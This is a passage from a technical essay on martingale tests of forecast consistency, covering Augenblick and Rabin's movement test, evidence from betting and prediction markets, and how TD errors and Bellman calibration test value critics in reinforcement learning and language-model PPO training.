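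The advantage of the movement test is that the size of its result is easy to interpret. Augenblick and Rabin divide average movement by average uncertainty reduction, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. The expected ratio for a correct forecaster is 1 whether the tester records her forecasts daily or monthly, whereas regressing each revision on the previous one requires the tester to choose a period length.

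The test is poor at detecting a steady drift towards one outcome, because an upward drift produces positive excess for forecasts below 50% and negative excess for those above it, and the two can cancel.

### What a single path can reveal

Movement can't be negative, so it can't often be far above its average. If a path starts at 50% and ends in certainty, the probability that its total movement exceeds 5 is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this 5% limit also holds for totals above about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that the threshold is closer to 1.31. Four swings between 20% and 80% add up to 1.44, which is above the numerical threshold but below the proven one.

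But no single path is smooth enough to show that the forecasts are wrong. They imagine a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. He has a tiny chance of making one each day and a 50% chance of finishing the campaign without one. If he doesn't make one, the forecast rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that total movement is close to zero. In this example, half of the paths of a correct forecast look like this, and the other half contain a sudden fall, which raises average movement enough to match the average reduction in uncertainty.

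This example also shows that a test can mislead even with a larger sample. A tester who saw only the smooth path would have hundreds of small revisions, all in the same direction, and an ordinary test of the mean would wrongly reject a perfect forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin therefore advise using such a test only if total movement across all paths is at least 3, a rule of thumb they found by simulation.

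### Four biases

Augenblick and Rabin connect excess movement to psychology with a simple model. A Bayesian multiplies her prior odds by the likelihood ratio of the signal, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the event will happen than if it won't. A biased forecaster first raises one of these numbers to a power:

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}.$$

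In their example she starts at 20% and receives a signal that is right 80% of the time. If 20% is the correct starting probability, a favourable signal has probability 0.32, which gives these averages:

| Forecaster | After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable one | Average | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 50% | 5.9% | 20% | 0 |
| Overreaction ($\beta = 2$) | 80% | 1.5% | 26.6% | +0.040 |
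| Underreaction ($\beta = 1/2$) | 33.3% | 11.1% | 18.2% | −0.011 |
| Base-rate neglect ($\alpha = 1/2$) | 66.7% | 11.1% | 28.9% | +0.053 |
| Confirmation bias ($\alpha = 2$) | 20% | 1.5% | 7.4% | −0.075 |

The errors from overreaction don't cancel out because they are larger when the signal contradicts the prior. The overreacting forecaster is 30 points too high after good news but only about four points too low after bad news. Base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to her prior, pulls every estimate towards 50%.

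The sign of the excess therefore doesn't distinguish overreaction from base-rate neglect, or underreaction from confirmation bias. Its size also doesn't reliably indicate how severe the bias is. In simulated paths of 20 signals, each right 75% of the time, base-rate neglect with $\alpha = 0.95$ raised the ratio to 1.14, and $\alpha = 0.85$ raised it to 1.66.

Augenblick and Rabin compared their movement test with two others on simulated samples of 100 paths each. It detected mild underreaction ($\beta = 0.85$) in 63% of samples, against 14% for a regression on the previous revision and 8% for a test of the mean revision. But when the forecaster updated correctly from a wrong prior of 60%, the test of the mean detected the error in 52% of samples and the movement test in only 6%. They did not include a regression on the present estimate, which would probably have performed much closer to their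 own test.

### Spurious movement from noise

Random errors in the recorded estimates increase excess movement on average. Suppose each reading contains an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A revision is the difference between two readings, so it includes both errors and its average square rises by $2\sigma^2$. The average measured uncertainty reduction stays the same, because the errors lower measured uncertainty by an average of $\sigma^2$ at both the start and the end of the path.

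With a standard deviation of 0.05, each revision gains 2 × 0.0025, or 0.005, and ten revisions gain 0.05. A perfect forecaster who goes from 50% to near certainty should have a movement of almost 0.25, so she would appear to move about 20% too much. (The errors must shrink when her estimate is close to 0% or 100%, since a reading can't go outside that range, and this reduces the bias.)

Recording the forecasts more often makes the problem worse. Genuine movement does not grow with the number of readings, but a hundred revisions would add 0.5 to the measured movement, twice the genuine amount. A tester can repeat the calculation using only every tenth reading. If most of the excess disappears, it probably came from noise or from overreactions that quickly reversed. As in the regressions, taking two independent readings at each date removes the bias.

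Rounding usually matters less. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, rounding to the nearest 5% left the ratio at about 1, and rounding to the nearest 10% raised it to 1.09. The effect varied erratically with the strength of the signals.

### Forecasters, baseball games and a betting exchange

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of real forecasts:

| Forecasts | Sample | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
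|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on geopolitical events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people on 291 events | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball website, 2006–2010 | 926,083 forecasts for 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange, 2006–2014 | 7.4 million prices for 286,257 sporting events | 1.05 |

The volunteers came from professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. The organisers encouraged them to update their forecasts but did not pay them for accuracy. Their forecasts moved 20% too much on average, and the tendency to move too much seems to be a stable personal trait. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

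These figures include a step that Augenblick and Rabin added to the end of each path, from the final forecast to the true outcome. Without that step, the test needs no outcome labels, and the ratio rises to 1.32. Noise alone could explain the original excess only if the errors in forecasts near 50% had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. That is too large for typing errors or rounding. Random changes of mind could be responsible, but they would be a real fault in the forecasts.

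FanGraphs estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams won from similar positions over about ten years. Its forecasts moved slightly too little, and with almost a million of them, the result is very unlikely to be chance. This may be because baseball had changed, making the old winning rates inaccurate, or because the algorithm uses only the current position. If a 2–0 lead was informative but the algorithm ignores it once the score is 2–1, each forecast can be calibrated while the path violates the martingale property.

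Betfair's prices were much closer to the ideal. Their small excess movement shrank to about 1% when Augenblick and Rabin removed trades of less than 1% of the average size, which suggests that much of it was trading noise. But prices moved too much early in games and too little towards the end, and these errors offset each other in the average.

### Overreaction to weak news and underreaction to strong news

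Augenblick and colleagues attribute this pattern to how people judge the strength of news. People usually know whether news should raise or lower their estimate, but not by how much. When they are unsure of its strength, they treat it as closer to average than it is, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

Augenblick and colleagues first tested this with cards. A computer picked one of two decks with equal probability, and 500 participants saw one card from it and gave the probability of each deck. If 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple deck were spades, for example, a spade should raise the probability of the green deck from 50% to 55%. Earlier experiments with a single signal of this type had only used signals that were right at least 60% of the time, and most had found underreaction. This experiment used 16 signal strengths, from barely informative to right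 about 95% of the time.

Participants overreacted to signals that were right less than 60% of the time and underreacted to those that were right more than two-thirds of the time. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Measuring strength $S$ as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, Augenblick and colleagues found that the average perceived strength was close to

$$\hat S = 0.88\,S^{0.76}.$$

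By this formula, people answer about 56% when the correct answer is 55%, and 83% when it is 90%. They switch from overreacting to underreacting at 64%. Participants who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors in both directions, as we would expect if uncertainty about signal strength causes the errors.

Everyone in this experiment started at 50%, where the movement test cannot detect anything. The experimenters could see the errors only because they knew the correct answers. A second card experiment also used starting probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3 and showed the same pattern, along with modest base-rate neglect.

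In a more natural experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning at various points in an imaginary game. In the first quarter, a basket that takes the lead is weak evidence of who will win, but in the fourth it is strong evidence. Compared with an outside statistical estimate, the fans overreacted in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth, switching on average in the third.

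Augenblick and colleagues compared movement with uncertainty reduction in betting and financial markets. They used over five million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events, and roughly 20 years of S&P 500 option prices, which imply probabilities for the index's future level. Because they couldn't observe the strength of each piece of news, they used the time left as a proxy. Today's news is weak evidence about the index's level in three months but strong evidence about its level tomorrow.

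If forecasts are correct, a regression of average movement on average uncertainty reduction across different times to resolution should give a constant of zero and a slope of one. In both markets the constant was positive and the slope was below one. Option-implied probabilities moved back and forth for months while little uncertainty disappeared. In the last two weeks before expiry, movement was no greater than uncertainty reduction.

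Noise could produce part of this result. It adds movement even when there is no news, and errors in measured uncertainty reduction flatten the slope, though Augenblick and colleagues calculated that the flattening was small. Option prices also include risk premia, so the sports data and the experiments are clearer evidence about how people update. The experiments are especially useful because they found the same reversal when the correct answers were known.

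### Forecasts of quantities and threshold martingales

Movement is limited because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. A forecast of next year's sales, by contrast, can swing by a million units and back without violating martingale consistency if the forecaster started out uncertain enough. Augenblick and Rabin show that the squared revisions of such a forecast should, on average, add up to the fall in its variance, but a tester needs to know the variance to use this result.

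Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, turn forecasts of quantities into probabilities, assuming that the forecaster gives a full distribution at each date. The tester fixes a threshold at the start, such as the 75th percentile of the first sales forecast, and then tracks the forecast probability that sales will end at or below it. If the forecasts are correct, that probability is a martingale, and its total movement should average 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Products with very different sales can go into the same test, because each has its own threshold but the same starting probability. In 250 simulated series with correct forecasts, the average movement was 0.179, well within sampling error of 0.1875.

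For a real application, they chose a quantity that is already a probability, the home team's chance of winning an NBA game. They had the score every 15 seconds in 4,622 games from 2015 to 2019 and kept the last season, 1,161 games, for testing. Each game's forecasts started at 50%, before the forecaster knew which team was at home, and ended with the result, so the average movement should have been 0.25.

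| Forecast | Average movement | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference only | 0.437 | 0.1649 |
| Score difference weighted by time played | 0.377 | 0.1598 |
| Weighted forecast after filtering | 0.253 | 0.1589 |

The first model gives a five-point lead the same weight in the first quarter as in the last ten seconds. Early leads often disappear, so its probabilities swing far too much. Letting the weight grow during the game helps, but the forecasts still move 50% too much.

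Foster and Stine then corrected the forecasts without changing the model. They split each forecast into contributions from the news in each 15-second interval. In a martingale, a piece of news keeps the same weight in all later forecasts, but in the model's forecasts the weights changed over time. Their filter replaces the changing weights on each piece of news with their average. They prove that this can't increase the expected squared error, although it sometimes produces probabilities slightly below 0 or above 1. The gain in accuracy was tiny compared with the fall in movement. A forecast can therefore be far too volatile even when there is little room to reduce its average error.

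### Kalshi prices during live games

The identity also gives the expected movement of a market price. If a contract stands at $p$ with $\tau$ hours left, its expected remaining movement is $p(1-p)$. If that movement is spread evenly over the time left, the expected squared revision in the next hour is $p(1-p)/\tau$. A contract at 50% with 100 hours left should then have a typical hourly revision of five percentage points, and one at 90% with the same time left should have one of three points.

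Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, combined this formula with a term for trading activity and made about 6.8 million hourly forecasts of volatility on Kalshi. Their model beat a standard financial volatility model by 15% on a score for prediction intervals. The assumption that information arrives evenly fitted sports contracts less well than economic ones, because sports prices jump at particular events. The total expected movement is the same whether information arrives evenly or in bursts, but a tester who assumed an even flow could mistake the price jump after a decisive goal for an overreaction.

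*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) examines how Kalshi's prices responded to individual events in 1,438 NBA games between April 2025 and May 2026. It compares the price each minute with a benchmark probability based on the pre-game price, the score, the time left and other public facts. It estimates the benchmark for each game from other games. When the benchmark rose by 10 points, the price rose by only about 6.4 points in the same minute.

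Errors in the benchmark could produce a figure below 10 even if traders reacted perfectly, and the benchmark was no more accurate overall than the live price (both had a Brier score of 0.164). Later price changes are better evidence, because benchmark errors alone can't make them predictable. If the price had moved 10 points less than the benchmark, it moved a further 2.0 points in the benchmark's direction over the next five minutes. Angelini and De Angelis put more weight on a larger figure, 4.6 points, which subtracts later changes in the benchmark. But a benchmark that is briefly too high will soon fall back, which inflates the larger figure even if the market is efficient.

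Brief pricing errors could also create some predictable movement. The response in the first minute stayed near 0.66 even when the analysis included only periods with active trading and narrow gaps between buying and selling prices, so inactive markets do not explain it. Prices adjusted quickly to conspicuous events, such as lead changes, in busy markets and less completely in thin ones. Traders could not easily exploit the delay. Trading on it gained about 0.4 cents per one-dollar contract measured at the midpoint between buying and selling prices, but lost about 1.2 cents at actual trading prices.

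The response was weakest, at about 0.51, in close games near the end. That agrees with the finding that people underreact to strong news. Angelini and De Angelis found an incomplete response throughout the game, however, while Augenblick and colleagues found too much movement early on. These findings are compatible, because a price can take several minutes to adjust fully to a basket and still swing too much over a quarter. A regression on the latest news would detect the delay, and a comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction would detect the excessive swings.

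## Testing learned critics in reinforcement learning

A forecast of a basketball game concerns one result at the end, whereas a critic predicts a total of rewards, some of which the agent collects along the way. To test a critic for martingale consistency, the tester has to add the collected rewards back and allow for discounting. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the true value of state $s$ under policy $\pi$, let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and define

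$$M_t = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} r_{t-1} + \gamma^t V^\pi(s_t).$$

This is the expected return of the whole run, given everything that has happened up to time $t$. Like any series of conditional expectations of one fixed quantity, it is a martingale. Each step changes it by

$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \gamma^t\big(r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^t \delta_t,$$

where $\delta_t$ is the TD error. The expected change is zero, so the expected TD error is zero too. In the earlier example of a certain reward two steps ahead, the values rise from 8.1 to 9 and then 10, but $M_t$ stays at 8.1 because 0.9 × 9 and 0.81 × 10 both equal 8.1.

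*Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (Jia and Zhou, 2022) proves this for systems that change continuously. It also proves a converse, that a function is the true value function if it equals the final payoff at the end and its estimates plus the rewards so far form a martingale from every starting state. The condition is equivalent to the Bellman equation, but Jia and Zhou knew of no earlier work in reinforcement learning that had stated it in this form.

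### Groups of states chosen beforehand

The test takes the same form as the revision regressions. For any number $Z_t$ that the tester can compute at time $t$, a correct critic satisfies

$$E[Z_t\,\delta_t] = 0,$$

which mathematicians call an orthogonality condition. If $Z_t$ is 1 for states in a chosen group and 0 for all others, the condition says that the average TD error within the group is zero. Someone testing a chess critic could take all positions in which the program is a pawn ahead after 20 moves. A negative average there would mean that the critic's estimates for such positions tend to fall, so they start too high. As with forecasts, the tester must define the group by facts available at the time, and not by who went on to win.

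Training may already have made the critic pass some of these tests. Jia and Zhou show that the standard TD learning algorithms solve the orthogonality conditions for a few choices of $Z_t$. If a critic adds up weighted features of the state, such as piece counts in chess, the simplest algorithm adjusts the weights until the average product of the TD error and each feature is zero. Once training has converged, such a critic will pass a test based on piece counts even if it has other faults. A test based on a feature the critic doesn't use, such as the safety of the king, is more informative.

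A critic can also pass every test of this kind if its estimates don't depend on how the run ends. In one of Jia and Zhou's examples, the critic predicts where a random walk will finish using the formula $\theta x^3$, where $x$ is the walk's current position. The correct prediction is $x$, which the formula can't produce. The most accurate choice is $\theta = 4/15$, but TD learning settles on $\theta = 0$, so the critic predicts zero everywhere. Its estimates never drift, and the error shows up only when they are compared with where the walk actually finishes.

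### Why squared TD error misleads

Since a correct critic's TD errors average zero, a developer might decide to train or rank critics by their mean squared TD error. But a correct critic does not minimise it. For a given state $s$,

$$E[\delta^2 \mid s] = \big(E[\delta \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\delta \mid s).$$

The expected TD error in a state is the Bellman error at that state, which is zero for a correct critic. The variance of the TD error comes from new information about what will happen next, and a critic can reduce this variance by responding less to that information.

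Suppose that state A leads to B or C with equal chance and no reward. B always pays 1 and ends the run, while C pays 0 and ends it. Without discounting, the true values are 1/2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Call the critic's estimates $a$, $b$ and $c$. The expected sum of squared TD errors in a run is

$$\tfrac12\big[(b-a)^2 + (1-b)^2\big] + \tfrac12\big[(c-a)^2 + c^2\big].$$

It is smallest when $b$ is halfway between $a$ and 1, $c$ is halfway between $a$ and 0, and $a$ is halfway between $b$ and $c$. The solution is $a = 1/2$, $b = 3/4$ and $c = 1/4$.

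| State | True value | Estimate with the least squared TD error | Average TD error of that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 3/4 | +1/4 |
| C | 0 | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The true values have an expected sum of squared TD errors of 1/4, and the wrong ones only 1/8, because they replace one large jump with two smaller ones. The average TD error over all states is zero for both critics. Grouping the errors by state exposes the fault, because the wrong estimate for B always rises and the one for C always falls. Jia and Zhou credit a three-state counterexample to a 2009 paper by Richard Sutton and colleagues. They also quote Sutton and Barto's textbook statement that minimising squared TD error achieves "something more like temporal smoothing than accurate prediction".

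To measure the squared Bellman error without the variance, the tester needs to sample two independent next states from the same starting state and multiply the two TD errors, instead of squaring one of them. With the true values in the example, each TD error from A is +1/2 or −1/2. Its square is always 1/4, but the product of two independent errors is equally likely to be 1/4 or −1/4, so it averages zero, the correct squared Bellman error for true values. Sampling twice is easy in a simulator that the tester can reset, or with a language model, which can continue the same text twice. A robot cannot return to exactly the same state, so its tester has to rely on averages over groups of similar states.

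Shorter time steps make the problem worse. Over an interval of length $\Delta t$, the predictable part of a TD error is proportional to $\Delta t$ and the random part to $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. Their squares are proportional to $\Delta t^2$ and $\Delta t$, so when the steps are short, the squared TD error is almost entirely noise. Jia and Zhou prove that minimising the squared error then selects the critic whose estimates follow the smoothest path.

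In their simplest example, the critic predicts where a continuous random walk will be at time 1, using the formula $[1+\theta(1-t)]x$ for a walk at $x$ at time $t$. The correct $\theta$ is 0. The expected sum of squared changes is $1 + \theta + \theta^2/3$, which is 1 for the correct critic and has a minimum of 1/4 at $\theta = -3/2$. Their simulations converged to $-3/2$. Until time 1/3, the resulting critic predicts that the walk will finish on the opposite side of zero from its current position.

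Jia and Zhou's alternative compares every estimate with the rewards that the run actually produced. They prove that minimising the error between the two gives the closest approximation to the true values that the critic's formula allows, but the method requires complete runs. *Policy Evaluation and Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Markov Regime-Switching Systems* (Zhang, Li and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to systems that switch abruptly between regimes, where the switches add further noise to the squared TD error. For systems with sudden jumps, *A Continuous-Time Actor-Critic Framework for Jump-Diffusion Controls with Normalizing Flows* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the random part of the TD error as a separate term. The formula for that term contains the system's volatility and jump sizes, which a tester often doesn't know.

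### From Bellman error to value error

A tester who has found a Bellman error will want to know how wrong the values themselves are. If the critic estimates $V(s)$, the gap between the true value and its estimate is

$$V^\pi(s) - V(s) = E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \delta_{t+k} \;\Big|\; s_t = s\Big].$$

Just as revisions add up to the distance from the first estimate to the outcome, the discounted TD errors add up to the actual return minus $V(s)$, whose average is the value error. If no Bellman error is larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, then, because the weights $\gamma^k$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$,

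$$\max_s |V^\pi(s) - V(s)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The value error can be up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest Bellman error, which is 100 times for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. Without discounting, the multiplier is the number of remaining steps. If a critic estimates the probability that a 1,000-token answer will be correct, a drift of 0.0005 per token can add up to an error of 50 percentage points. A drift this small is hard to detect between consecutive tokens, so testers should compare estimates hundreds of tokens apart.

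Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that with a discount factor of 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about half the average Bellman error to 100 times as large. The Bellman error can be much smaller than the value error because errors in the same direction mostly cancel when the tester subtracts one estimate from the next. A critic whose values are all 1 too high has a Bellman error of only 0.01 in size. If its errors were instead +1 or −1 at random, its values would be just as inaccurate on average, but its average Bellman error would be about 1.

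Missing data can hide value errors of any size. Suppose the data contain only one step, from one state to another, with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that values the two states at 99 and 100 has a TD error of 0.99 × 100 − 99 = 0. If no reward ever follows, both values should be zero, but the data contain no step from the second state that would reveal this.

Fujimoto and colleagues used simulated robots to test how much this matters. Their critics estimated the value of taking a given action in a given state. The simulations were deterministic, so they could compute the Bellman error exactly from one next state. They trained some critics to minimise squared Bellman error directly and others by fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation moves each estimate towards the reward plus the discounted next estimate, while holding that target fixed for a time. The data came either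 from the policy they wanted to evaluate or from noisier versions of it.

| Robot and data | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, same policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest data | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, same policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
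| Humanoid, least noisy data | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |

The Bellman errors are mean squares, and the value errors are fractions of the average true value. In the last row, the direct method had a Bellman error about 260 times smaller and a value error 23 times larger, so choosing the critic with the smaller Bellman error would have picked the wrong one. But when Fujimoto and colleagues compared only critics trained by the same algorithm, on data from the policy itself, the two errors were strongly correlated, so in that setting a falling Bellman error is some evidence that the critic is improving.

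### Bellman calibration

Checking every state separately is usually impossible, because most states occur only once. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group states by the critic's own estimate. A critic is Bellman calibrated if

$$V(S) = E_\pi\big[R + \gamma V(S') \mid V(S)\big],$$

where $S$ is the present state, $R$ the reward and $S'$ the next state. Among all the states that the critic values at 7, for example, the reward plus the discounted next estimate should average 7. It is the orthogonality condition for every $Z_t$ that depends only on the present estimate.

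The true value function satisfies the condition, but so do some poor critics. In the A–B–C example, a critic that always outputs 1/2 puts every state in one group. Its TD error is zero at A, +1/2 at B and −1/2 at C, so the group's average is zero and the critic passes. A critic that assigns 1/2 to A, 3/4 to B and 1/4 to C fails because it separates B from C and is wrong about both.

Van der Laan and Kallus measure calibration error as the root mean square of the groups' average TD errors. Squaring a group's measured average would count sampling noise as error, so they multiply each observation's TD error by its group's average, estimated from the other observations in the group. These other observations take the place of the second next state.

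The method also works with logs from a policy other than the one under evaluation. Suppose the agent in state A chooses between B and C. The policy under evaluation chooses each half the time, but the policy that produced the logs chose B 80% of the time. A correct critic's TD error is +1/2 on steps to B and −1/2 on steps to C, so it averages +0.3 in the logs. To correct for this, the tester weights each TD error by the evaluated policy's probability of taking the action divided by the logging policy's probability. Steps to B get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and steps to C get 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, which brings the average to zero.

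In practice, the tester may have to estimate how often the logging policy took each action. Van der Laan and Kallus therefore combine the weights with a model $\hat q(s,a)$ that predicts the reward plus the discounted next estimate for each action:

$$\hat Y = \sum_a \pi(a \mid S)\,\hat q(S,a) + \hat w(A \mid S)\,\big[R + \gamma V(S') - \hat q(S,A)\big].$$

The sum is the model's prediction for the evaluated policy. The second term multiplies the model's error for the logged action $A$ by the estimated weight $\hat w$. The estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the model is correct. If the weights are correct, the second term cancels the model's errors on average, and if the model is correct, the second term averages zero even when the weights are wrong.

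The procedure for correcting a miscalibrated critic sorts states into bins by the critic's original estimates and gives every state in a bin the average of $\hat Y$ over that bin. The new values change the targets, so the procedure recomputes $\hat Y$ and repeats until the values settle. If the critic starts with values of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 for A, B and C, one round changes B to 1 and C to 0, and leaves A at 1/2, the average of 3/4 and 1/4. These are the true values. The critic that always answers 1/2 doesn't change, because all its states fall in the same bin. A second version fits a curve that never falls as the original estimate rises and uses the flat stretches of the curve as the bins, so they don't have to be chosen by hand.

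With $n$ observations and $B$ bins, the sampling part of the remaining calibration error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}\log\frac{n}{B}},$$

and further terms cover errors in $\hat w$ and $\hat q$ and stopping the repetition early. The result does not require the critic's formula to be able to express the true values. Value error is harder to control. Their bound on it adds the calibration error to the error of the best predictor that sees only the critic's output, and multiplies the sum by a factor that includes $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor grows if the policy visits states that the data seldom cover.

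In simulations, recalibration worked best on critics that ranked states well but had the wrong scale. After a change in rewards, correcting an old critic with 100 recent samples reduced its mean squared value error by 37%. When the distortion was curved, the version of recalibration that chooses its own bins cut the calibration error by 46% but the squared value error by only 8%.

They also tested critics for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their recommended version reduced calibration error by 21% to 23%, but the mean squared Bellman error did not change and the error in the policy's overall value fell by only 2%. A critic can therefore become noticeably more consistent without becoming much more accurate.

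### Calibrating a simulator with TD errors

Engineers can use the same conditions to tune a simulator. Zeng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Difference Calibration of Black-Box Simulators*, consider a simulator with adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the friction under a robot's feet. Running it forward from a state many times gives an estimate $V(s;\theta)$ of the future return. The real system supplies only single steps, each with a state, a reward and a next state. They choose the parameters so that

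$$E\big[\delta(\theta)\,\nabla_\theta V(s;\theta)\big] = 0,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_\theta V$ measures how the simulated value responds to each parameter. If some setting reproduces the true values exactly and the equation has only one solution, it recovers that setting. Otherwise, under further conditions, the value error is at most a constant multiple of the smallest error that the simulator can achieve.

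The simulator does not supply the gradient, so Zeng and colleagues estimate it by making small random changes to the parameters and rerunning the simulator. The equation multiplies errors in this estimate by the Bellman error. If the simulator can match the true values, the Bellman error is zero at the solution, and the gradient errors have no lasting effect on two of the three algorithms. The calibration error of these two can then shrink almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of simulator runs. If the simulator cannot match the true values, it shrinks only as fast as one over the cube root or fourth root.

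A second stage estimates any remaining value error. This error is the expected sum of discounted TD errors, so it satisfies a Bellman equation with the TD errors as rewards. The first stage has already computed the TD errors, so the second stage needs no further simulator runs.

### What breaks the test

A critic's estimates are correct for only one policy. Suppose a critic correctly gives a policy a 50% chance of solving a problem, and further training raises that chance to 60%. If the critic stays the same, its TD errors on new runs will add up to +0.10 on average. If the critic is updated between two estimates, the difference between them reflects both new information about the run and the update itself. The tester should therefore use saved copies of both the policy and the critic.

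Weighting can correct for data from another policy only if that policy sometimes took the relevant actions. In the example above, if it chose C once in 1,000 visits to A, each such step would have a weight of 500, so a few observations would determine the result.

Some critics estimate the value of the best available action rather than the value of a fixed policy. They take the highest of several estimates in the next state, which introduces an upward bias when the estimates contain errors. Suppose two actions are both worth zero, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5. Without discounting, a correct estimate of zero for the present state would then show an average TD error of +0.5, while an inflated estimate of 0.5 would pass the test. The tester can avoid this bias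 by using two critics with independent errors, one to select the action and the other to estimate its value.

Hidden information causes a problem similar to forgetting. For example, an agent might pass a sign that is equally likely to be green or red, walk down a corridor that looks the same either way, and then receive 1 if the sign was green and 0 if it was red. For a critic that sees only the agent's present view, the most accurate estimates are 1 at a green sign, 0 at a red sign and 1/2 in the corridor. These estimates always fall by 1/2 after a green sign and rise by 1/2 after a red one, so they are not a martingale, as the test correctly shows. But no critic without memory could be more accurate.

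Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026), in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*, propose measuring such effects by splitting TD errors into the discounted difference of a single function of the state and a residual, which they interpret as the effect of hidden or long-range dependence. But chance also produces a residual. With the true values in the A–B–C example, the TD error is +1/2 on the way to B, −1/2 on the way to C and zero afterwards. No single function can explain all of these errors, because the first two require it to differ between B and C, while the zeros require it to be the same at both. A large residual is therefore weak evidence of hidden information unless the tester knows how much of it chance would produce.

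A critic that reads all the text so far avoids the corridor problem because each new state contains the previous one. The problem returns if an agent replaces its earlier text with a summary.

### Critics in language-model training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses a critic that reads a language model's answer and estimates the final reward after every token. In tasks with checkable answers, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting. The true value is then the probability that the model will finish with a correct answer, so the critic's outputs form a forecast path. PPO judges each token by its advantage, a weighted sum of later TD errors:

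$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this equals the final reward minus the present estimate. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%. The final reward then has little effect on the early tokens of a long answer, and any drift in the critic's estimates is credited to or blamed on tokens that did not cause it.

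Developers often started the critic as a copy of a reward model trained to score finished answers. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that this made training fail on problems requiring long reasoning, as answers got shorter and accuracy fell. It attributes the failure partly to bias in the critic's initial values. Its remedy was to train the critic before changing the policy, and to use $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets while keeping 0.95 for the advantages. *VAPO* (2025) adopted both measures, and *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, also trains its critic before its policy.

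The usual measure of these critics is explained variance:

$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)},$$

where $R$ is now the final reward. It is 1 for a critic that predicts every outcome and 0 for one that always gives the same answer. Below 0, subtracting the critic's estimate adds noise to training. *EVPO* (2026) finds that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools and rewards each stretch of work by the change in the critic's estimate, it reached 0.79 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.76 for one with 3 billion. The method began to outperform ordinary PPO when explained variance passed 0.60, though this threshold rests on just two model sizes. *Le Critique* (2026) raised explained variance in every environment it tried by giving the critic information that the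 policy did not have.

Explained variance is a poor test of martingale consistency, because adding 0.3 to every estimate leaves it unchanged. Its highest possible value also depends on how much the text so far reveals about the outcome. In the A–B–C example, the true values have an explained variance of 0.5 over both steps, because what follows A is unpredictable. A better check uses the variance identity from the stock-market tests. For a correct critic, explained variance equals $\mathrm{Var}(V)/\mathrm{Var}(R)$, the variance of the estimates divided by that of the outcomes. Both are 0.5 for the true values. The smoothed estimates of 1/2, 3/4 and 1/4 have an explained variance of 0.375 but a ratio of 0.125, so they are not extreme enough.

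A critic can also improve at ranking answers while its probabilities get worse. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses a trained critic in place of the reward. Across nine saved versions of the critic, explained variance had a 0.98 correlation with the ability to rank correct answers to a problem above wrong ones. Between training steps 200 and 300, the critic's overall ranking ability improved, but among answers it scored above a fixed threshold, the share that were correct fell from 80% to 54%.

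*Start Classifying* (2026) points out that if a critic is too optimistic, failures receive large penalties and successes small rewards. If the true chance of success is 50% and the critic gives 70%, the advantages are −0.7 and +0.3, which average −0.2 instead of zero. With $\lambda = 1$, this miscalibration does not change the average direction of training in theory, but it makes the updates noisier. A critic that assigned probabilities to ranges of values had better Brier scores and calibration than the standard critic, which outputs a single number.

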